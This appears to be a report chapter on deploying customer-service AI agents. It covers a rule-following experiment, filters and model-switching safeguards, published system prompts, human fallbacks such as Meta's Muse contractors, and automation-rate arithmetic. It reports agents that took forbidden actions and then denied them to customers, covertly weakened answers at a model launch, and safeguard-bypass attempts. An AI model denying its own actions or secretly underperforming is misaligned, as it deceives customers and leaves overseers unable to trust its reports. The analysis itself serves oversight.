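| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 91.7 | 89.7 | 82.1 | 88.5 | 93.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 93.6 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 91.7 | 92.3 |
| All four | 90.5 | 88.8 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 92.1 |

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was correct in 93.6% of cases with a reviewer, the highest of the four models, and in 82.1% when it had to search for the policy, the lowest. The 11.5-point gap combines two changes, because the reviewer harness also had the whole manual in the prompt. Compared with the plain tool loop, searching lowered this model's accuracy by 7.6 points and the reviewer raised it by 3.9.

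The results for the other models were different. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 5.1 points higher with search than with the whole manual in its prompt, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored about the same in every harness. There is only weak evidence that the effect of a harness generally depends on the model. Huyut's test of the interaction gave a p-value of 0.07, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold. This means that if the harness affected all four models alike, chance would still produce a pattern at least this uneven about 7% of the time. The evidence that the harness mattered for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is much stronger, with a p-value below 0.001.

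Across all four models, the violation rate rose from 9.6% to 11.5% with search, a difference that could be due to chance. The agents broke a rule in 17.1% of the 111 conversations in which they never retrieved a relevant section, and in 10.3% of the other 513. The missing text probably explains part of this gap, but it may not explain all of it, because some situations may be both hard to search for and hard to handle. With the manual in the prompt, the agents handled every case about customers in financial difficulty correctly, compared with 84% with search.

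Adding the harmless customer history raised violations from 9.6% to 11.1%, a small but statistically significant increase. The reviewer lowered them to 6.4% without increasing over-refusals, but it required about 1.8 times as much input.

Someone reading only the conversations would have missed many of the violations. In 26% of the 287 conversations with a violation, two language-model judges agreed that the agent had denied the action it had just taken. Typically, the agent cancelled a loan after the deadline, then told the customer it could not cancel because the deadline had passed. The scripted request for an exception may have invited such denials, so the exact share is uncertain. But a bank that checks quality by sampling transcripts would count these cases as correct refusals.

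The experiment used an invented bank and moderate-sized models with their reasoning mode switched off. Stronger models may make fewer of these mistakes. The experiment still helps the kitchen goods retailer decide what to ask about retrieval. It needs to know which documents the agent searches, who can edit them, how soon a policy change reaches the index, and what the agent does when it finds nothing. It also needs a log that stores the retrieved passages and the actions taken, not just the conversation. A link to the policy the agent applied would help the customer, but it is no substitute for a correct answer. Moffatt's chatbot gave a wrong answer even though it linked to the right page.

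### Rules in code and instructions in a prompt

Huyut's bank had no coded rule to block forbidden actions, so every action the agent requested went through. The experiment therefore measured how well models obey written rules when no code enforces them. Even with the whole manual in the system prompt, the agents broke a rule in 9.6% of conversations.

The agents did worst on rules that involved counting days. In cases about withdrawing from a loan, they were correct only 67% to 71% of the time, depending on the harness. The reviewer made no difference there, probably because it was the same model and miscounted in the same way. A few lines of ordinary code can count the days correctly every time, and Huyut recommends using code for date limits and running totals.

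An instruction in a system prompt makes a behaviour more likely, though the model may fail to follow it, whereas a hard-coded rule applies to every action that passes through the code.

Code can still produce wrong results. If the order database contains the wrong delivery date, the code will reject a valid return every time. The model can also influence a rule through the data it supplies. If the retailer's code automatically pays damage claims under $75, but the model decides whether a complaint counts as damage, then the model determines who gets paid within that limit.

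Agent products use several kinds of rules, and each has typical weaknesses.

| Kind of rule | What it checks | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | The amount of a proposed payment | Pays, blocks or sends the case to a clerk | Two $60 refunds pass a $100 limit if the code does not add them up |
| Blocked action | The tool or account involved | Rejects the request | The agent gets the same result with another tool |
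| Approval gate | The type of action | Waits for a person's decision | An action missing from the list goes ahead without approval |
| Input filter | The customer's message, and sometimes retrieved text | Blocks the text or sends it elsewhere | It misses unusual wording or blocks a harmless complaint |
| Output filter | The model's draft reply | Withholds or replaces the draft | It catches a card number but not a false promise |
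| Prewritten refusal | Which rule was triggered | Sends a fixed text | The text gives the wrong reason or goes out of date |

Besides blocklists, many filters use classifiers, which are usually smaller models that estimate whether a text belongs to a forbidden category. The code that blocks a flagged text is a fixed rule, but the flag is an estimate, so the filter can block harmless text or miss forbidden text. A developer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes such a choice. When Claude Fable 5 launched, its filter blocked almost all biology questions, including many that were almost certainly harmless, because Anthropic considered missing a dangerous request far worse than blocking a harmless one.

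### When a filter makes the model look cautious

A tester who sees a refusal may credit the model for it, even if the model never received the request. This could happen with Fable 5, one of two forms of the same underlying model that Anthropic released in June 2026. Fable 5 is for general use and runs behind classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. Claude Mythos 5, released at first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, runs without the cybersecurity classifiers.

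In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. An outside partner also sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, and it complied with none of them, even when the partner used 30 publicly known techniques for getting around safeguards. These results do not show that the underlying model is incapable of helping with an attack, because Anthropic described Mythos 5, the same model without those classifiers, as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world at the time. Some of the refusals may come from the model's own training, but the partner's test cannot distinguish the effect of training from that of the classifiers.

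The distinction matters when the filter is missing. Suppose the provider of the refund agent tests it in the chat window, where an input filter removes abusive and manipulative messages. The retailer then connects the agent to its email inbox without the filter, so the model gets messages it never had to handle in the test.

Caution can also come from the system prompt. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that some of the model's answers about suicide and self-harm had become worse, and that changes to the Claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with this and some child-safety problems. A company that builds its own product on the model does not automatically get those changes, so it has to write suitable instructions itself and test whether the model follows them.

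Even an active filter covers only certain cases. A classifier for cyberattacks does not stop a forged receipt, and a blocklist in English may miss the same demand in Portuguese. People can also search for wording that gets past a filter. Anthropic reported that, in a brief testing period, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a general method of bypassing Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The outcome in cases the filter doesn't cover depends on the model, so a tester has to examine the model's behavior separately.

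The best way to separate the causes is to run the same requests with the filters on and then off. If the provider does not allow this, a log of which part refused each request would help. For each rule, the retailer needs to know the condition, the resulting action, the text that the customer sees, and whether code, a classifier or a prompt instruction enforces the rule. The provider may have good reason to keep exact thresholds from the public, since a fraudster who knows the limit can claim slightly less.

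### System prompts that developers publish

Some developers publish the system prompts of their chat products. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight developers in November 2025 in *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Anthropic and xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, published system prompts. The institute found no such transparency for the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. In July 2026, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) again credited Anthropic with publishing its prompts. Anthropic has continued to publish them since then, and its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains a version dated 9 November.

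OpenAI's Model Spec, which is about 28,000 words long, describes the behaviour that OpenAI trains its models towards and which instructions take priority when they conflict. It explains how a model should respond to a system prompt, but does not include the contents of ChatGPT's system prompt.

Anthropic's published prompts cover the Claude.ai website and the mobile apps. The software developer Willison (2026) writes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that they do not cover Claude Code or the company's office assistant, Claude Cowork. They also do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies build products on the model. The Future of Life Institute noted in 2025 that even the website's published text lacked the descriptions of the model's tools.

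Willison found another gap in September 2026. The published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations, but the model could describe detailed rules for using it. He asked where the rules came from. According to the model's reply, the software adds separate blocks of instructions for features such as memory, web search and file creation. A model's account of its own input can be wrong, but the rules this model described appear nowhere in the published prompt, which supports its account.

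xAI's collection has wider coverage in one respect, because it includes text that the company adds to requests from other companies' products. It has had gaps as well. In July 2025 xAI blamed antisemitic posts by Grok partly on a line in the system prompt that told it not to fear offending people. Willison found that this line did not appear in the history of published prompts. xAI updated the collection by hand at the time, so the public version could differ from the one in use.

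Companies that build on another developer's model may not know all of its instructions either. Willison (2025) reported signs that GPT-5 had a hidden system prompt when developers used it through OpenAI's API, in addition to any prompt they wrote. This published material would not help the customer with the cracked kettle, because the refund agent's prompt comes from the agent's provider and the model developer does not publish it.

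A published prompt can still help outsiders recognise text that the model did not compose freely. The prompt for Fable 5.1 contains a sample exchange in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. The sample reply declines to draw Sonic, a copyrighted character, and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison sent the same request and got nearly the same reply, including the axolotl. Without the published prompt, he would probably have thought the axolotl was the model's own idea. The reply he got was close to a scripted one, although the model could have written something else.

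### Routers and safety fallbacks

Model switching means that a request goes to a different model from the one the user expects. To save money or time, a router estimates how difficult each request is and picks a model. For the retailer, a router might send "Where is my parcel?" to a small, cheap model and a disputed refund to a larger one. Routing fails when a request looks easier than it is. A short message such as "the kettle you replaced has cracked again" may go to the small model, although the answer requires the history of two orders.

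A safety fallback switches a request to another model when a classifier flags it as risky. When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, requests its classifiers flagged went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic said it would tell users whenever this happened, and that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains what users of the company's own apps see when the model changes. A notice appears in the conversation, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, so one flagged message can affect many later answers. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

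A user who can see that the model was switched may still not know why. The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a retrieved document could trigger a switch even if the user asked an ordinary question.

One restriction at launch applied without notice to users. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Fable 5 still answered these requests itself, so this was not a switch between models. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in one paragraph of a 319-page system card, where it also said that users would not see it. The company estimated that the practice affected about 0.03% of traffic, and defended it as a way to avoid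 helping the developers most willing to break its terms.

Researchers and developers protested within hours, mainly because a user could get a worse answer and have no way of knowing it. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible by the next day's report. Its help page now lists such requests among those that can cause a visible switch. The small percentage is an average over all traffic, including millions of requests that have nothing to do with AI development, so a researcher in that field could have run into the restriction every day.

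The rate of visible switches also depends on the type of work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected outside evaluators' experiences, which the table lists beside Anthropic's own figure. Some evaluators recorded switches and others recorded refusals, but the same classifiers caused both.

| Set of requests | Share that the safeguards affected |
|---|---|
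| All sessions, according to Anthropic | Less than 5% |
| Artificial Analysis's index of ten tests | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | About 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI measured 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Both figures are correct, but neither measures what the underlying model knows, because the first includes Opus 4.8's answers and the second includes the effect of Fable 5's filters. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a buyer who looked only at the index would have missed the difference on GPQA Diamond.

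Evaluators also had trouble telling which model had answered. Claude Code recorded the switch as a separate event in the log, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs and sort the tasks themselves. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over some or all of the work. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap does not measure the effect of the switch.

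These figures describe the launch version, and Anthropic has changed the safeguards several times since. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced a new classifier from July that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. In August, the company reported that an update had cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests, and that biology requests now went to the newer Opus 5. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may also pass some cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, according to an Anthropic help page.

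Products that other companies build through the API work differently. A flagged request to Fable 5 normally returns a reason for stopping instead of an answer. A provider that wants to switch such requests to another model must set that up itself, and its customers see a notice only if the provider programs one. If the refund agent's provider does not, neither the retailer nor the person with the cracked kettle will know that a different model handled the case.

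The retailer therefore needs to know which models can answer its customers, what triggers a switch, and whether the same tools, instructions and spending limits apply afterwards. It also needs to know how often switches happen on refund requests, since that rate may differ greatly from the average over all of the provider's traffic. The log has to record which model gave each answer. Otherwise the retailer may spend a week correcting its policy documents when a weaker model caused the errors.

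## Human fallbacks and how to count them

A log of which model gave each answer still leaves out the work that people do. Companies often promise to keep a "human in the loop", but the phrase covers very different arrangements. Axios observed in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) that it is still unclear who these people are and where they fit in. At the kitchen goods retailer, the human could be the customer who confirms a refund, the clerk who pays it, or a contractor who works for the provider and is unknown to the retailer.

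### Five kinds of human fallback

| Kind | What triggers it | What the person sees | Who usually knows | Effect on apparent autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by the user | An action that the developer marked as sensitive, such as a purchase | The proposed action, sometimes with a reason | The user | The pause shows the user that the software needs permission |
| Announced transfer to staff | Repeated failure, a large amount, or a request for a person | The conversation and the customer's records | The user and the staff | The user can see where the software stopped |
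| Unannounced completion by staff | The same events, or a provider's decision to give certain tasks to people | The request and any data the task requires | The provider and the staff | The software seems to have finished alone |
| Live guidance | The software signals a doubt, or a worker who is watching notices a problem | The task in progress | The provider and the staff | The software seems to have solved the problem itself |
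| Review afterwards | A random sample, a complaint or an alarm | The record of a finished task | The provider, and the user if the result changes | None at first, though a later correction may hide an error |

Users notice their own approvals, but approving is only part of the work some users do. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers about the coding agents they use at work. The developers configured the agent before giving it a task, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. An agent that rarely asks for approval can therefore still take up much of its user's time.

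If the harness sends a $400 refund to the clerk and tells the customer, she knows that the software has stopped and that she may have to wait. If the clerk pays the refund and nobody tells the customer, the clerk's involvement appears only in internal records.

In live guidance, a worker makes one decision and the software completes the rest of the task. Remote assistance for robotaxis works similarly. Suppose a customer asks for a refund but has two open orders, and the agent can't tell which one she means. A worker reads the conversation and picks the order, and the agent then pays the refund. The provider may record the refund as the agent's own work because software made the payment.

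It can be hard to tell whether staff are reviewing a finished task or helping to complete it. Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops let customers leave without stopping at a till. According to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse AI used human contractors for some calls* (2026), about 700 of every 1,000 purchases reportedly needed human review in 2022, although Amazon disputed the figure. If a sale becomes final only after a worker has checked it, the worker is helping to complete the sale, even if the company calls this work "review".

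### The contractors behind Meta's Muse

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that sends emails, shops and books travel, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Users can ask Muse to phone an American business, for example to book a haircut or check whether a shop has an item in stock. Muse then returns a transcript and summary of the call. Meta's employees had been testing the calls since August. On 16 September, two of Meta's AI leaders announced on X that the company was expanding the beta version.

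Meta told employees that people would make some of the calls. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026), an article on the technology site 404 Media, quotes an internal post in which Meta wrote that it had "added a human agent layer for calls to get completed". These "human agents" were call-centre contractors. Muse could pass a request to one of them, who would call and deal with the business. Meta described the product as confidential and asked employees not to share it outside the company.

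Reuters reported in *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse* (2026), published on 22 September, the same day as Koebler's article, that Meta had switched the feature on for half of its employees. They could join a group to opt out. The posts quoted in the two articles describe a test on employees, and Koebler could not determine how often a call went to a person.

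Besides the limits of the model's ability, another reason for using people was that businesses might hang up on an AI caller. One employee who tried to reach his insurance company through Muse complained that "they keep hanging up on Muse when they hear it is AI". A vice president in Meta's Superintelligence Labs, the unit responsible for its AI, wrote that in some tests human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98%. She said the rate for AI calls was lower but did not give a figure. Without that figure, an outsider cannot work out how many calls would fail without the contractors.

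According to an employee, at least one tester learned only afterwards that a person had made the call, and was worried about information they had shared in the belief that only software would handle it. Meta had announced the feature to its staff, but a general announcement is easy to miss or forget, so the tester needed to be told before giving Muse the details.

Other employees also objected on privacy grounds. Meta had advertised that each user's agent runs in its own virtual machine, an isolated computer in the cloud, and that Muse stores passwords separately. Employees pointed out that human callers undercut this promise, and one warned that a bug could expose information to the callers that they didn't need. Meta answered that the contractors had been extensively trained to keep data safe. An employee replied that training is not a security mechanism and asked Meta to let users choose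 whether people could make their calls. Stanciuc (2026) similarly points out in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* that Meta's assurances cover where the software runs but not what human callers may hear.

An employee who asked Muse to negotiate his internet and cable bill reported that the transcript showed the contractor on the call making a racist reference. The vice president apologised and promised that the contractor would not work on Meta projects again. She acknowledged that "it was a miss" to start the test without proper disclosures, and wrote that Meta had withdrawn the feature for now.

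Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, told Reuters that employees' response had been overwhelmingly favourable, and that Meta would release the feature only when it was ready and "with the proper disclosures". As Stanciuc noted, Roberts did not specify what the disclosures would contain or who would receive them. A message to the user before each call would have helped the tester, but the hairdresser who answers the phone would still not know why a stranger is calling on a customer's behalf.

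On 12 November, Meta released Muse's calling feature more widely, opening it to paying subscribers (Bell, *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*, 2026). Keverenge (*Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*, 2026) adds that the feature covers calls to businesses in the United States and that subscriptions start at $20 a month. Keverenge describes Muse as handling the conversation and mentions neither human callers nor a disclosure about them. The launch coverage therefore leaves it unclear whether contractors are making calls again.

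Google offers a similar feature, Call for Me, to some owners of its Pixel phones. The user can follow a live transcript and take over the call. This is also a human fallback, but the person who steps in is the user, who already knows the details and can see when the software gets stuck.

### Facebook M and other consumer agents

Meta, then called Facebook, had tried something similar in 2015, when it began testing M, a Messenger assistant that human "trainers" supported. M stayed in a limited test and never exceeded about 30% automation, which Stanciuc gives as the reason Facebook closed it in 2018. At that rate, people took part in at least seven of every ten tasks. Users may be happy with such a service, but each new user creates more work for the staff, so it is expensive to offer to millions of people.

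Staff also did much of the work behind the shopping app Nate and Presto's drive-through ordering system, and several newer companies openly describe using people. CNBC reported around 1 November 2026 that people still make some of the phone calls that users assign to agents, according to a Bengali summary by bdnews24 (2026). *Людей дратує коли їм дзвонить ШІ агент, частина компаній повертає людей-операторів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article with much of the same material, describes how three startups handle this.

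Dazzle AI, run by former Yahoo chief executive Marissa Mayer, passes certain tasks to human contractors. Mayer said that leading models are good at finding home repair services but may bungle booking a new roof. One customer was using the agent to replace a roof, repair a broken window and buy a glass tabletop at the same time. The agent confused the two kinds of glass and tried to work out whether the tabletop would fit in the window. Dazzle's software flagged the task, and a person fixed the mix-up in seconds.

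Duckbill sells human help to other companies that build agents. An agent can send a task through Duckbill's API, and Duckbill splits the task into small pieces that an ordinary adult can do reliably. A retailer that asks its agent's provider about staff might get an incomplete answer, because the people helping the agent may work for another company. At the third startup, Wajo AI, people handle phone calls and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out.

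These companies sell human help or depend on it, so they have an interest in presenting it as necessary. But their examples show that hand-offs can have different causes. A better model might not have confused the window with the tabletop, but it may not help if an insurer hangs up on every AI caller. An investor who expects staff costs to fall as models improve needs to know what causes most hand-offs.

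### Why a provider may want people involved

Human fallbacks can make a product safer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that developers cannot test every sequence of actions in advance, because they build agents to handle varied tasks without step-by-step instructions. Some mistakes are also hard or impossible to undo, so someone has to judge while the agent is working whether an action is appropriate.

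A person can also notice things the software was not built to look for, such as the tenth cracked kettle reported from one address. A person is less likely than a second call to the same model to repeat the model's mistake. A second call did not help Huyut's bank agents count days. A clerk with a calendar would probably miscount less often, or at least in different cases.

Human help can also be cheaper. Mayer said that without it, the agent in the tabletop case might have used an absurd number of tokens or never found a good solution. For a rare and confusing problem, a minute of a worker's time may cost less than dozens more attempts by the model.

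A high automation rate is therefore not always a good sign. If the retailer raised its limit from $100 to $1,000, fewer refunds would go to the clerk and the automation rate would rise, but the retailer would pay more fraudulent claims. A buyer who ranks products by automation rate alone rewards providers for removing human checks.

### When human oversight works poorly

The safeguard works only if the person pays attention, understands the case and has the power to change the result. Drawing on decades of automation research, Mitchell and colleagues argue that today's agents make all of this difficult. A user who has to approve one request after another stops reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. Meanwhile, the agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can check them.

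Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with a suggestion if they see it before forming their own view. A clerk who opens a case and first sees "Recommended: refund $400" is exposed to both.

Human fallbacks can become less reliable with long use. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when the system fails. She called this an irony of automation. If software settles all the easy refunds for a year, the clerk may become less familiar with ordinary claims and find it harder to recognise an odd one. Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals could harm later models if developers train on them.

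Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found code written by agents hard to review, so they took shortcuts, such as treating a passed test as a guarantee that the code was correct. Some also assumed that an agent would do what its plan described. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that the developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

This evidence is limited because 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, and interviews cannot measure how many errors the developers missed. Passi co-wrote both papers, so they are not fully independent. Mitchell and colleagues also argue for a position, and much of the recent evidence they cite concerns programming or writing with AI. A refund clerk may do better than a developer reviewing thousands of lines of code, because the clerk's job is narrower and has clearer rules.

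The research also applies better to staff who approve an agent's work than to staff who complete the task themselves. A contractor who makes a whole phone call is not checking a machine's work, so approval fatigue and automation bias matter less. The risks are those of any call centre, such as rudeness, mistakes and careless handling of personal data.

For approvals, the number of cases a person sees is a poor measure of how much protection they provide. Suppose a clerk receives 150 proposed refunds, 15 of them wrong. An attentive clerk might catch 12 of those and a tired one only 3, but the hand-off rate would be the same. The share of proposals the clerk rejects is more useful but still ambiguous, because a low share could mean that the model is accurate or that the clerk approves everything. The provider could tell which by adding deliberately wrong proposals to a test queue and counting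 how many the clerk catches.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding pauses at important points, rotating human supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue and helping them keep their skills. The retailer could ask its clerk to read each complaint before seeing the model's proposal and to handle a few ordinary refunds every week without the software.

### Three true claims about 1,000 refunds

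The automation rate is the share of tasks completed with no human fallback, over a stated set of tasks. Suppose the retailer receives 1,000 refund requests in a week, with these results:

| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| Completed through the model | 620 |
| Completed by coded rules alone | 200 |
| Completed by staff | 150 |
| Failed | 30 |

The provider could advertise any of three figures:

- **"97% resolved":** (620 + 200 + 150) / 1,000. This includes the 150 requests that staff completed.
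- **"82% without staff":** (620 + 200) / 1,000. This includes 200 requests that an ordinary program settled without the model.
- **"62% by the model":** 620 / 1,000. This leaves out the rules, which also work without staff.

All three are true. The automation rate is 82%, as long as no customer had to approve anything. A customer who approves an action is also a human fallback, so if 100 of the 620 customers had to confirm the payment before the agent made it, the strict rate would be 72%. A provider may reasonably leave these confirmations out of its count of fallbacks, but it has to say so.

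The choice of denominator matters too. A provider that drops the 30 failures as abandoned conversations can claim that it resolved every request and that 820 of 970, or 84.5%, needed no staff.

Counting steps instead of tasks can make a product look much more automatic. Suppose 100 tasks have 20 steps each, and a worker solves one CAPTCHA in 40 of the tasks. People perform 40 of the 2,000 steps, so 98% of the steps are automatic. But only 60% of the tasks are fully automatic, and the other 40% would stop at the CAPTCHA if no worker were available. The rate per task is more informative for someone who wants to know whether the product can work alone.

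The date of the count can also matter. If reviewers reverse 20 of the model's decisions two weeks later, those tasks also involved a human fallback, and the automation rate for that week drops from 82% to 80%. A company that publishes its figures on the first Monday will still report 82%.

### What happens without the staff

None of the three percentages measures how much the product depends on its staff. With staff, 30 of 1,000 requests fail, or 3%. Without staff, failures would rise to 180, or 18%, assuming that every request staff completed would have failed.

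This is the highest failure rate consistent with the table, if the other 820 requests really needed no help. The actual rate may be lower, because software sometimes hands over cases it could have finished. Uddin and colleagues found many such transfers among the failed runs they examined. Let q be the share of the 150 staffed requests that would fail without staff:

failure rate without staff = (30 + 150q) / 1,000

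If the software could have completed 40 of the 150 staffed cases alone, the other 110 would have failed without staff, so q is about 0.73 and the failure rate is 14%. To find q, the provider can rerun the staffed cases in a test copy of the product with no staff available.

The dependence on staff becomes visible when demand grows. Suppose requests triple to 3,000, with the same mix of cases, and staff can still handle only 150. The software completes 2,460 requests, and 90 fail, the same rate as before. Another 450 need staff, who complete 150 of them. If nobody else can take the other 300, they fail too, for a total of 390 failures, or 13% of requests.

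| Requests | Need staff | Staff complete | Fail | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150 | 150 | 30 | 3% |
| 2,000 | 300 | 150 | 210 | 10.5% |
| 3,000 | 450 | 150 | 390 | 13% |
| 6,000 | 900 | 150 | 930 | 15.5% |

Suppose there are N requests and staff can handle C cases. When more than C cases need staff, the failure rate is 3% + 15% − C/N. As N grows, C/N shrinks and the failure rate approaches 18%, the same as with no staff. The automation rate is 82% in every row, so a provider could keep advertising it while the service got much worse.

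In practice, some of the 300 customers may wait instead of getting nothing. If all of them wait and demand returns to 1,000 requests the next week, 150 new cases will need staff, which is all that staff can handle in a week. The backlog therefore stays at 300 cases, or two weeks of work. Until the retailer adds staff or some customers give up, each new customer who needs staff waits about two weeks.

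A change in the mix of requests can also send staff more than they can handle, even if the total number of requests and the software stay the same. Suppose 700 of the original 1,000 requests were simple damage claims, and staff received 35 of those and 115 of the other 300. The hand-off rates are then 5% and 38%. If the next 1,000 requests are half damage claims and half other refunds, about 217 will need staff at those rates, which is 67 more than the staff can handle.

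### Which figures to disclose

The calculations require more than one percentage. This table lists what a provider should disclose, with example entries for the invented refund agent.

| Figure | Why outsiders need it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-off rate by task type | An average hides the tasks that depend most on people | Damage claims 5%, other refunds 38% |
| Denominator | Dropping failed or abandoned requests raises the rate | All 1,000 requests received in one week, counted per request |
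| Trigger | Better models remove some causes of hand-offs but not others | Refunds above $100, two failed attempts, or a customer's request |
| Staff capacity | It determines how much growth the product can absorb | 150 cases a week, weekdays only |
| Waiting time | Customers experience a shortage of staff as delay | Half within one working day, 95% within three |
| Data seen by staff | Users may share less if they know that a person will read it | Name, order and full conversation, but no card number |
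| Failure rate without staff | It shows how far the software can work alone | 14% in a test with no staff available |

The hand-off rate has to include every fallback in which a person affects the result, including unannounced completion and live guidance. The provider should report user approvals and later corrections separately, because they put the work on different people. It also has to count workers at companies such as Duckbill, or it could lower its hand-off rate by outsourcing.

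Different outsiders need different rows. A customer needs to know the waiting time and, before she types anything sensitive, what staff can see. The retailer needs the triggers and the capacity so it can arrange extra help before the holidays. An investor most needs the hand-off rate by task type and the failure rate without staff, which show how many more workers a larger business would need.

A provider may object that capacity and staffing are trade secrets, or that figures from a small trial would be misleading. It could give the public a range and give business customers exact numbers under a contract. If it hasn't measured how often the agent fails without staff, it can publish the 3% and 18% from the first table as lower and upper limits, provided it says that the upper limit assumes every case in which staff stepped in would otherwise have failed. Outsiders could later test the claimed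 rates by sampling the provider's logs, but only if the logs record each time a person steps in.

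## What system cards say about the whole agent

A provider that has counted its hand-offs still has to publish the figures, and an obvious place is the system card, which many AI developers already release with a new model. Most of these cards describe the model in detail but describe the product around it only in part.

### From model cards to system cards

System cards grew out of model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. A model card would describe, in a page or two, what a trained model was for, how its developers had tested it, and whether it worked less well for some groups of people. The format suited models that did a single job, such as detecting smiles in photographs.

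Software around a model can change the result, so researchers and companies began to document more than the model. Gursoy and Kakadiaris proposed system cards in 2022 for AI that supports decisions in public policy. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, also covered measures outside the model, such as usage rules and monitoring for abuse. Staufer and colleagues list a dozen formats for documenting AI but found that only their own was both comparable and designed for agents. The Harness Card that Zhang and colleagues propose would fill part of this gap.

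OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 2025) separates safeguards in the model from safeguards in the product. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful tasks and resist prompt injection. The product runs the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach, and lets users configure network access. A company that uses the model in its own harness gets the training but has to build its own sandbox.

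For the refund agent, a report on the model could show how often the model obeys an instruction hidden in a receipt. A report on the product would show how often fraudsters get paid despite the filters, the $100 limit and the clerk, and how many honest customers those safeguards turn away.

### What 30 agent products disclose

The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues released in February 2026, is the most detailed survey of what developers publish about agents. They used language models to find 95 candidates and selected 30 that met their criteria at the end of 2025. Each product had to be publicly available, work on general tasks without much setup, and act through tools with limited supervision. It also had to attract wide public interest or come from a large or prominent developer. The index covers 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise products, most of them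 platforms where businesses set up agents for their own work.

Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, or 1,350 in total. The fields cover the company, the technology, the user's control, the agent's conduct on the web, and safety. The researchers used only public information, such as documentation, websites and demonstrations, and a second researcher checked every entry. Developers then had four weeks to send corrections. About 23% replied in some form, but only 4 of the 30 gave substantive comments.

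| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| All fields | No information for 227 of 1,350 |
| Safety fields | No information for 135 of 240 |
| System card about the agent itself | 4 of 30 products |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | None found for 25 products |
| Testing by third parties | No information for 23 products |
| Source code | 23 products fully closed, 7 with an open framework or harness |
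| Telling people by default that they are dealing with AI | No documented practice for 21 products |
| Detailed record of the agent's actions for the user | 10 products |

Safety fields make up 18% of all fields but account for about 59% of the gaps. Enterprise products lacked the most safety information (66% of fields), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat products (44%). Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent had information in only one. Developers were more willing to publish capability results, and nine products came with capability benchmarks, often without matching safety results. According to the AI Agent Index website, only 4 of the 13 products with the highest levels of autonomy disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent.

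The four products with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One case study in the paper lists only two, but the main findings and the website give four.) Only companies that also develop the agent's underlying model had published such cards.

Anyone can also read the published code of the seven open products and find out, for example, when the harness retries a failed tool call. But the code does not show how a particular business has configured the product, which documents the agent searches, or who answers when the agent hands over a case.

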